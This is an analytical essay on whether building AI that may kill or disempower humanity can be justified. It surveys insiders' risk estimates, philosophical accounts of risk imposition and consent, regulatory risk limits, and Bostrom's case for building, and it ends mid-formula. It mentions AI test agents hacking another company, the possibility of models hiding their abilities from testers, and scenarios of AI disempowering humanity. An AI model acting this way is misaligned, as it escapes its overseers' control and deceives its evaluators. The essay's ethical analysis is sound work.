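# The ethics of building AI that may disempower humanity, and of the prestige attached to building it

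## What developers say about the danger, and what is being judged

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of their leaders and employees say the technology could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future, yet they continue to build it. Judging that choice means asking whether anyone may expose other people to such a danger, what could justify doing so, and who shares the blame. It also means asking how far the prestige of the work explains why talented people do it.

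In this report, a frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. "Catastrophe" means human extinction or disempowerment. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not people survive.

### Losing control without dying

Disempowerment needs more explanation than extinction. In a city a century from now, everyone might have a good home, excellent medicine and as much entertainment as they like, while AI systems run the firms, the power stations, the police and the courts. The residents might still hold elections. But if most of them wanted something large, such as a coastline free of data centres, they would have no way to get it. A strike would fail because nobody needed their labour, a boycott would fail because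 they owned too little, and no official would have to obey the vote. Perhaps nobody in the city would suffer, but their descendants would live within limits that no human could change.

The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents something like this as a likely result of the present course of AI development. AIs that cared even slightly about human welfare would keep people alive and comfortable, because doing so would take only a sliver of the available resources, but they would keep nearly everything else. One reader objected that the balance is fragile, because AIs with slightly less regard for humans would let them die out and AIs with slightly more would share power. Another pointed out that a billionaire could give each of us a couple of dollars without noticing, but doesn't. People's comfort in the example depends on the continuing goodwill of others, which is one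 reason to class the outcome with extinction. It is still plausibly less bad than extinction, so treating the two as equal requires a justification.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which no one has to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Pay for labour accounts for around 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending for around 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Cultures need people to carry them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them.

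AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes the need for people. A firm that insists on close human oversight becomes less competitive than one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a voice. The firms that benefit spend some of their money influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. No AI system has to rebel or deceive anyone for this to happen, and Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop it. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks (roughly the city above), from absolute disempowerment, in which machines outcompete people for land and energy and people struggle to meet basic needs.

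Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in this scenario hardly resist. Its feedback loops all speed up disempowerment, whereas past technologies also provoked resistance that slowed or redirected them. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly set off by the mere expectation of superintelligence. That is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but a weaker reason to think that people would win, since the process takes away the leverage they would fight with (their labour, taxes and spending). Either way, the scenario complicates any judgement of developers, because they could contribute to disempowerment without making a machine that attacks anyone.

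### The numbers insiders give

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure is his own and not an official Anthropic estimate. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He called the risk from current models "low", according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*.

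Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, is even more critical of his new employer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important part in it, and that no developer has an adequate plan. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He took the job anyway because he thought it might be the best way he could help.

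People higher up have said similar things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of very dark scenarios at 10–25%, according to the French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned that humanity may lose control to self-improving systems and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Outside the companies, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, has put the chance that AI wipes out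 humanity at 10–20%.

In a survey from February 2026, the organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small invited gathering for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees before the event for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. This group was already worried, because people who think the danger negligible rarely make a career of working on it. One critic estimated that the guest list represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject.

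Less selected groups give lower figures, though not reassuring ones. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that work Grace and colleagues published in 2024 found a median of 5–10%, depending on the question's wording, and a mean between 15% and 20%. The mean in that work is well above the median, as it is among the Summit attendees, because a minority gives very high numbers.

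These figures measure different things. Hubinger was estimating the chance of everyone dying within ten years, Carlsmith set no date, and the Summit question combined extinction with disempowerment. The Summit respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and that of permanent disempowerment much higher, but added that a disempowered humanity might not mean a bad future. Another would not count as disempowerment any future in which considered human preferences still have a major influence.

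The quantity that matters for judging a builder is *p*, the probability of catastrophe that a given person assigns to building superintelligence. Most of the figures do not give *p* directly. A forecast for the next decade also includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction within the decade at 10%, thinks only superintelligence could cause it, and puts the chance that anyone builds superintelligence by then at 50%. For that person, the chance of extinction within the decade, given that someone builds it, is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. So published forecasts may understate the danger that forecasters see in building superintelligence.

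A "likely" catastrophe ordinarily means one with a probability above 50%, and most of the insiders quoted here do not call catastrophe likely in that sense. But people also use the word for a risk far above anything that other industries accept. Aviation authorities ask manufacturers to show that a failure condition that would destroy an airliner has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is roughly 1.2 in a million per hour, more than a thousand times as high. Even a 1% risk over ten years would be about a hundred times the aviation figure. The comparison is crude, since the aviation standard applies to each failure condition separately and engineers can test for those conditions. A moral argument that works at 50% may fail at 1%, so each argument below needs to be assessed with *p* at 1%, 10% and 50%.

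### The people who reject the premise

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded his own company, AMI Labs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was equally unworried by the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face. He said the agents did what people had asked them to do, inside badly designed enclosures, and that the incident was preventable. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall) likewise argue that the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

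Poor security may well explain how the agents got out, but that doesn't show that better security would contain a far more capable system. If LeCun is right that many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, that is a reason to worry about what they build next.

In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun went further and called the idea of AI taking over the world science fiction. He said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no overwhelming machine can suddenly appear. If he is right, that counts against a sudden takeover but has little bearing on gradual disempowerment.

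Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the fear, which treats it as a separate species, a potentially superintelligent actor in its own right. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They consider it enormously important, but still a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its effects to arrive over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis and stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Both pieces predate the incidents of summer 2026, though a normal technology could also lead to a company being hacked.

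The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the concept of superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, so one cannot simply extrapolate from animals through humans to a machine that knows everything. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument does not need this extrapolation. He says that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last in the everyday sense, and that at some point this process passes the human level. His reply does not settle the central question of how much a system could do with better reasoning if it still had to wait for experiments.

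Other critics question whether the developers are reliable witnesses. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the public takes the builders' word because they are the builders, and that the myth of their genius feeds the myth of the machine's power. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* raises the objection that the insiders' percentages have no sound basis. This objection has some merit, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate the odds. But an estimate without a firm basis could as easily be too low as too high, so the objection does not justify a builder in acting as if *p* were zero.

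Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks that AI carries real risks but rejects extinction by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he draws a more useful distinction by accepting Coxon as a witness to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think while denying that he has expertise on some of the rest. Testimony about the builders' beliefs already helps a good deal in judging them morally. If LeCun is right, those who build superintelligence while fearing it are mistaken about the danger, but given what they believe, they are still gambling with everyone's life.

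That assumes the warnings are sincere, and some commentators suspect they are a sales pitch. Alexander answers that researchers without company ties are just as concerned, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. LeCun calls Amodei "deluded" and the talk of extinction the worst marketing campaign imaginable. These points make it hard to believe that the warnings are generally a pretence, though they don't prove that any particular executive is sincere.

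### Three builders and four questions

People who build frontier AI disagree about whether it is dangerous and whether the outcome would be bad. LeCun expects no catastrophe, and might have to answer for whether he reached that view with enough care. Carlsmith fears the danger but has gone to work at a frontier developer anyway, and Wang likewise runs AI at Meta while warning of lost control. Others would welcome the outcome, or a version of it, because they regard succession, the replacement of humans by AI as the beings who shape the future, as a good thing. They could agree with Hubinger about every fact and still see no catastrophe to prevent. One person can also hold a mix of these views, such as fearing extinction but being quite relaxed about a disempowerment in which the AIs keep human values.

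Someone who asks whether it is wrong to build such systems may be asking any of four things. The first is whether a person or company may build them at all, given the risk, the possible gains and what others would do instead. The second is whether the person who builds them is blameworthy, which depends on what they believed, how carefully they formed that belief and how free they were to refuse. The third is whether the builder's motive matters, be it duty, money or the glory of being first. The fourth is how everyone else should respond, whether by law, by protest, or by giving or withholding honour.

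Whether an act is wrong, how much the person is to blame for it, and whether their motive is good are separate questions. An engineer might read the arguments carefully and conclude that *p* is negligible when the evidence actually supports 10%. It may be wrong for her to build the system, but it would be hard to blame her much for it. A company head might want above all to go down in history, and still lower the total risk because his company happens to displace a more careless rival. What he does may be permissible, but his motive is still worth knowing because it bears on what he will do when safety requires giving up the lead.

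The right response doesn't follow automatically from the other answers either. Even if Carlsmith was wrong to take the job, public contempt for people like him might drive cautious people out of the companies and leave the work to people who don't worry about the danger. Or it might make the work harder to staff. Which would happen is partly an empirical question, and judging his choice doesn't answer it.

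## Why imposing a risk on everyone can be wrong

Anyone who drives to work might kill a stranger on the way. In Britain, a driver's chance of killing someone in a given year is roughly one in tens of thousands, and hardly anybody thinks this makes driving wrong. So risk imposition (exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs) can't be wrong in itself. If building superintelligence is wrong because of the danger, it must differ from driving in some way that matters morally.

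In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses the driving example to defend building. He argues that we also put people at risk when we talk to them, since we might give them the flu, so the fact that an act risks death can't settle whether it is wrong. He adds that anyone who argues about the numbers has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. He is right about the first point, but the rest doesn't follow. A probability can matter because it goes into a sum of good and bad outcomes, or because it affects how strong a complaint a particular person has. Philosophers have developed accounts of both kinds, and they have somewhat different implications for a developer whose *p* is 1% and for one whose *p* is 10%.

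To keep the arithmetic simple, "catastrophe" below means that everyone dies. If *p* includes some chance that humanity is disempowered but lives comfortably, the expected deaths are lower.

### Adding up the expected deaths

The simplest approach is to multiply *p* by the number of people alive, which is about 8 billion. A developer whose *p* is 1% imposes 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. At 10%, it is 800 million, more than the population of Europe. A driver's expected toll is a tiny fraction of one death. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, as the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calculates in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*.

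If *p* is 10%, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, but in fact either everyone will die or nobody will. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) explains when averages are a good guide. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Because there are so many crashes, chance evens out, and making belts optional would kill about 100 more people a year. Chance can't even out in a single unique event. Hansson says that some effects, such as nuclear war, are so extreme that they wouldn't average out even if people made every decision on earth by comparing averages. Extinction is surely one of these effects.

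This doesn't help the developer much, because if averages are a poor guide to one-off disasters, people have more room to be especially cautious about such disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second option has half the expected deaths, yet a cautious person could reasonably prefer the first to avoid the larger disaster. Intuitions differ, though, even when the expected deaths are equal, as with a certain loss of 800 million people and a 10% chance of losing all 8 billion. Some would take the gamble because it probably kills nobody, and others would take the certain loss because the survivors could carry on.

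Häggström has a different reservation, which is that multiplying minuscule probabilities by enormous harms gives strange results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively expects 10 million billion people to live in future. If they also count, a one-in-a-million risk means 10 billion expected deaths. With Bostrom's larger estimates, even a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> can mean trillions of expected deaths, and nobody could cross a street if risks that small had to be avoided. Häggström therefore doesn't treat the calculation as decisive at one in a million, and he thinks the argument doesn't need future generations when everyone now alive might be dead by 2030. But his reservation has little force at 1%, because that isn't a minuscule probability, and people wouldn't board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

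The more serious problem is that the sum also has to include benefits, no matter who gets them. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose economic value to Sweden as a whole exceeds its harm to health, although the neighbours bear all of the harm and receive little of the money. He also imagines a gas leak in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the one competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

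### A right not to be put at risk

The repairman seems to have a claim of his own that the total doesn't capture. One way to express it is as a right not to be killed that also covers risks of being killed. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk must be before imposing it no longer violates that right. If no risk is small enough, nobody may drive in a town where other people live.

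The obvious solution, which Nozick didn't find credible, is a cut-off below which a risk violates nobody's rights, say one in a million. In the tradition he was discussing, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. A theory that sets no minimum size for harms that are certain has no principled way to set a minimum probability either.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on rights offers a better solution. She distinguished infringing a right, which is acting against it for any reason, from violating it, which is acting against it without adequate justification. David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), defended a general right that other people not impose risks of harm on us. With Thomson's distinction, such a right need not forbid almost everything, since a driver may infringe it every morning with adequate justification. Hansson likewise starts from a right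 that holds unless something overrides it, and he calls the question of what can override it the "exemption problem". No solution is generally accepted, and Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, complains that the few attempts remain philosophical sketches.

We can judge clear cases without a finished theory, and a *p* of 10% looks like a clear case. The worry that a ban on imposing risks would forbid everything comes from very small risks, such as the danger that one stranger's driving poses to you. If a neighbour ran an experiment in his garage with a 1% chance of killing you, you would have a much stronger complaint about the experiment than about his driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that any reasonable prohibition on killing has to cover acts with a large risk of killing.

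So the right gives each person a serious claim against the developer whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and other people's profits don't simply cancel that claim. This answers Decker, because the probability affects how strong each person's claim is, and we can see that without adding up outcomes across people. He could reply that a theory of rights has to take its limits from elsewhere. According to the Encyclopedia, such limits do seem to need ideas that duty-based theories don't supply, such as the size of the benefit. But using those ideas doesn't commit anyone to the view that only the total outcome matters.

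The account leaves out the loss of everyone at once, with nobody left to carry on, because that loss isn't part of any individual's right. A man who imposes a 10% risk of death on one person wrongs that person as much as the developer wrongs each of us.

If the right exists, it also affects what governments may do. Doody, writing about pandemic lockdowns, describes a view on which citizens have a right against significant risks of grievous harm. On this view, the state may use force to prevent those risks without violating the rights of the people who want to impose them. The same defence would apply to a law against building superintelligence.

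### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson answers the exemption problem by trying out rules and revising them. He begins with the rule of ordinary risk analysis, that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless the benefits outweigh it. This rule permits the Swedish factory, so he tries requiring that the benefits to the person at risk outweigh the risk. But that would forbid driving, because other people's journeys put you at risk without benefiting you.

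Hansson's solution is reciprocity. Other drivers put you at risk, and in exchange you may drive and put them at risk, which leaves all of you better off. He extends this to exchanges of different risks. For example, you might live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone who does use it lives near another factory that supplies you. People may then impose risks on one another within a social system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage. But such a system could still assign its dangerous jobs to a lower class who are only slightly better off than they would be outside it. In his final version, the system must therefore also be equitable and give each person a fair share of the advantages.

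Driving passes this test fairly easily. A frontier developer has more trouble, because the risks aren't exchanged. A farmer in Bangladesh who faces a 10% chance of death from a laboratory in California can't impose a comparable danger on its engineers, and wouldn't want to. The salaries and shares also go to people she will never meet, so the developer has to argue that she benefits in some other way, perhaps through new medicines, and that this benefit exceeds her risk. If she has 40 years left to live, a 10% chance of dying soon shortens her expected life by about four years, and a 1% chance shortens it by about five months. New medicine could conceivably add five months to her life, but four years is much harder to imagine, and in either case she would need reliable access to it.

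Hansson's rule lets people trade very different risks against each other, so a developer might reply, with some justification, that the relevant system is technological progress as a whole, which has done that farmer a lot of good. But she can accept vaccines and electricity and still ask whether she would be better off if the system left out this one project. Compensation is also difficult. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers when people can justify risky but beneficial activities, such as everyday driving, to one another, and what they owe the victims. Motorists carry insurance so that people they injure can claim compensation, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or claim it.

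Hansson's rule also requires the developer to give good reasons for exposing this particular farmer to the risk, whereas in ordinary risk analysis it is enough to show that the risk is acceptable in general.

### What each person could reasonably reject

The central idea of contractualism, the moral theory T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, is that you must be able to justify yourself to each person. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. The objections have to come from individuals, who can't pool small objections into a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, which Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* explains, a technician called Jones is trapped against live wires during the World Cup final, and freeing him means cutting the broadcast for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none of them has an objection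 nearly as strong as his, so you should cut the broadcast.

Contractualists disagree about how to assess objections to risk. On the ex ante view, a person's objection depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while on the ex post view it depends on what actually happens to people. Suppose a disease will paralyse one arm in each of a million children. A vaccine would prevent this, but give each child an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Ex ante, the vaccine is in every child's interest, so nobody can reasonably object. Ex post, about ten children will die, and a child who dies has a much stronger objection than a child whose arm is paralysed. The ex post view therefore seems to forbid the vaccine, which is hard to believe.

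The ex ante view also has implausible implications. In an example from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, the authorities can release a hazard over Florida, where one man, Bob Johnson, will certainly lose a leg, or over California, where forty million people will each face a small risk of death. Suppose that exactly one Californian will die. Each Californian faces a 1 in 40 million risk, which gives them a much weaker objection than Johnson has to the certain loss of his leg. On the ex ante view, the authorities should therefore release the hazard over California, even though someone will die. But if they learned who that person was, the same view would imply that they should release it over Florida, although the number of deaths at stake would not have changed. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen thinks such problems count against both the ex ante and ex post views, and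 proposes a version of contractualism that considers the harms people suffer as well as the risks they live under.

In both examples, the camps disagree because small separate risks add up to the near certainty that someone dies. Extinction is different because everyone's risk comes from the same event. A machine that gave each of 8 billion people an independent 1% chance of death would almost certainly kill about 80 million of them. On the ex ante view, each person would object to a 1% risk, while on the ex post view, the victims would object to death itself. A machine with a 1% chance of killing everyone would probably kill no one. If ex post contractualists discount an objection to death by the chance that there will be a victim, which is a natural way to apply their view before the outcome is known, they give it 1% of its full weight, as the ex ante view does. So the dispute between the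 camps matters less for an AI developer than for a vaccine programme. Oddly, though, the ex post view then gives a stronger objection to the machine that kills one person in a hundred than to the one that might kill everybody. Like the account based on rights, contractualism has no obvious place for the loss of humanity as a whole.

If building superintelligence has a 10% chance of disempowering humanity, everyone alive has a strong objection to building it. An investor who would lose a fortune if it weren't built has a weak objection by comparison. At 1%, it is less clear whether building it is wrong, because some people might have equally strong objections to not building it. For example, a woman might have a fatal illness that superintelligence might cure, and the strength of her objection would depend on how likely the cure is.

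Rethink Priorities argues that contractualists should usually give money to prevent malaria rather than extinction, because a donor can lower each person's risk of extinction only very slightly, perhaps by one part in 10,000. But it concedes that this changes if AI is dangerous enough and the donor can make a large enough difference. A developer who creates a danger of 1% or 10% affects each person's risk far more than that donor does.

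### Whether anyone has agreed to it

Häggström opens his paper with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver is annoyed at the delay and asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so of course you say no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences, and thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. First, nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case. Second, the stakes are vastly greater on both sides, since GPT-5 might also do an enormous amount of good. Third, the driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman asked hardly anyone. The third is the hardest to dismiss, since a sceptic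 might reply to the first two that an unknown probability could turn out to be lower than feared, and that a 1% risk is more tempting when the prize is bigger than five minutes.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the author of a leading AI textbook, makes the same complaint. In February 2026 he told AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this a total dereliction of duty. According to TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, a summary of a podcast interview, he has also stressed that the companies do it without our permission. The odds in Russian roulette are similar to some insiders' estimates. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, which is within the 10–25% range that Dario Amodei gives for very dark scenarios. Even if *p* were only 1%, the equivalent of one bullet in a hundred chambers,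 it would still be wrong to point the revolver at a stranger.

Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, which has no prize except survival. But a surgical patient can normally refuse the operation. The fact that the builders would die too does little to justify the risk they impose on others, just as a taxi driver's presence in the car does little to justify endangering the passengers.

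If AI builders had to meet medicine's standard of informed consent, under which patients learn the risks and may refuse, each of the world's 8 billion people would have a veto, and somebody would use it. Hansson points out that people with vetoes over risk could stop one another from driving or from heating their homes with coal, and society would stop functioning. Around two billion people are young children, who can't give consent. What "informed" would mean is also unclear, since attendees of a single safety summit put the risk at anywhere from 5% to 95%. Häggström, citing an earlier paper by Hansson, accepts that anything short of a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because people couldn't opt out.

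A developer who can't get everyone's consent can easily comply by not building, so the requirement isn't impossible to meet. A better objection is that we don't demand everyone's consent for dams or power stations. That objection works when the risks are small and people share the benefits, because few people then have good grounds to refuse, but most people have excellent grounds if *p*, the probability of disempowerment, is 10%.

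Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to under fair conditions, such as not knowing which place in society they will occupy. John Rawls thought people would then choose the arrangement with the best worst case, which seems to rule out a gamble that could kill them all, unless refusing it is just as bad. John Harsanyi, however, thought they would choose the highest expected benefit, so they might accept the gamble if the possible benefit were large enough. Decker claims that if you offered everyone now alive "some risk of death in exchange for immortality", they would take it. He offers no survey, and "some risk" could mean 1% or 50%. A healthy 20-year-old and a dying 80-year-old would probably answer differently, and the 80-year-old can't accept the risk on the 20-year-old's behalf.

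Häggström says AI companies need democratic consent, partly because their plans would transform work and society even if nobody died. He thinks getting that consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw no sign of this.

Sir Frank Layfield, who led Britain's public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, reported in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to judge. According to the document that resulted, he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of industrial risk, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. This is a reasonable model of how a legislature can stand in for individual consent, with officials publishing the danger, people debating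 it, and accountable politicians setting a limit.

Legislation works less well as a substitute for individual consent when the risk comes from superintelligence. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a vote of Congress, even after an exemplary debate, would leave the other 96% without a say. A treaty would do better, though many governments don't represent their people. Democratic decisions also bind the losing side partly because it can win a later election and reverse the policy, which would be impossible after extinction or permanent disempowerment. Legislation would need more than a bare majority in one country to stand in for consent to this risk, and a legislature's failure to act doesn't count as consent.

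Opinion polls are quick and could cover many countries, but the answers depend on wording and the results give nobody authority to act. Polls are more useful for showing that consent is absent than for obtaining it. Häggström cites surveys suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The signatories chose themselves, so the number of signatures doesn't show what the public thinks, but it would still be difficult for a developer to claim that the world has agreed.

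### How much risk is too much

If builders can't get everyone's permission, the size of the risk they may take matters even more. Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the Faust parameter, the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save us from other extinction threats. Häggström says only that his own is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

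He does warn against applying the parameter to one product at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from every rival. If each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, the cumulative risk passes 50% at the 35th release. At 1% it takes 69 releases, and at 10% only seven. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

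OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and by September 2026 it had begun to roll out GPT-6. No catastrophe followed, but that does little to show he was wrong. In Hansson's example, an engineer sends a very heavy load over a bridge without reinforcing it, although there is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. The bridge holds, but most of us still think she did wrong. Survival is also only weak evidence that the danger was small. If you had thought it equally likely that the release carried a 10% risk and that it carried none, seeing everyone survive should lower your confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to about 47%. A long run of uneventful releases would tell you more if the models were similar, but later models are much more capable than earlier ones.

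The paper's argument about safety testing has also held up well. Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers and doubts that their tests can meet it. Tests can't cover every situation a model may meet in use, and a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. The testers also have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face.

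Regulators of older industries have set numerical limits on tolerable risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Above that, a risk is tolerable if the operator keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable and people get some benefit from it. A risk becomes unacceptable at around 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have it imposed on them for society's sake. HSE says that it normally rules out risks above these limits whatever the benefits, and weighs costs against benefits below them. Its framework therefore combines something like a right not to be exposed to the highest risks with something closer to a calculation of expected harm for the rest.

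A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, which is roughly a hundred times the limit for the public. A 1% risk over ten years is ten times the limit, and a 50% risk is over 600 times. A developer would need to keep the ten-year risk to 0.1% or less to stay within the limit. HSE estimates that an average person's risk of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so a 10% risk over a decade would roughly double that person's yearly risk of death.

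That limit applies to each individual, and HSE has a separate one for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major site intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A 1% annual risk of extinction would be 50 times as high, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people.

Nobody designed these rules for superintelligence. HSE based its criterion for large accidents on the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warns that the criterion may not suit even a burst dam. It calls its numbers guidelines, to be read with common sense. It also says that the individual limits "rarely bite", but that is because most industries do much better than the limits require. In the late 1990s, for example, the yearly risk to the British public from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million. Engineers can also base a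 figure for gas on past accidents, whereas *p* is a judgement. Still, a developer who sincerely puts *p* at 10% can hardly object if someone compares that figure with the limit for a chemical plant.

The limits may loosen somewhat for nuclear power. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* reports that an independent taskforce wanted ministers to take responsibility for defining tolerable nuclear risk. In the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers promised an expert panel on how regulators and industry should interpret the framework. If they relaxed the public limit tenfold, a 1% risk over ten years would just meet it, but a 10% risk over the same period would still be ten times the new limit.

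HSE allows an activity in the unacceptable region to continue if there are "exceptional reasons". A developer who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases might well claim to have such a reason.

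## Whether the hoped-for gains can justify the risk

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. A developer who expected superintelligence to prevent most of those deaths would have a far better excuse for endangering people than a factory owner who wants to make money. Nick Bostrom, who is best known for warning about human extinction, has given the most detailed version of this excuse.

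*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops the comparison with surgery. It describes a patient with severe heart disease and perhaps several months to live. An operation might kill him at once or give him many years of better health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone will die within a few decades even if nobody builds it.

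The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom told readers that this may be one part of a correct view, though he doesn't claim it is the correct view. The results are useful even to people who reject this view, because they show how strong the case for building AI is when future generations are left out.

### How much danger a longer life could justify

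In Bostrom's simplest model there are two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Let L0 be the average person's remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, and L1 the figure if the launch succeeds. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore gives the average person (1 − p) × L1 years, and it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × L1 > L0, or p < 1 − L0 / L1.

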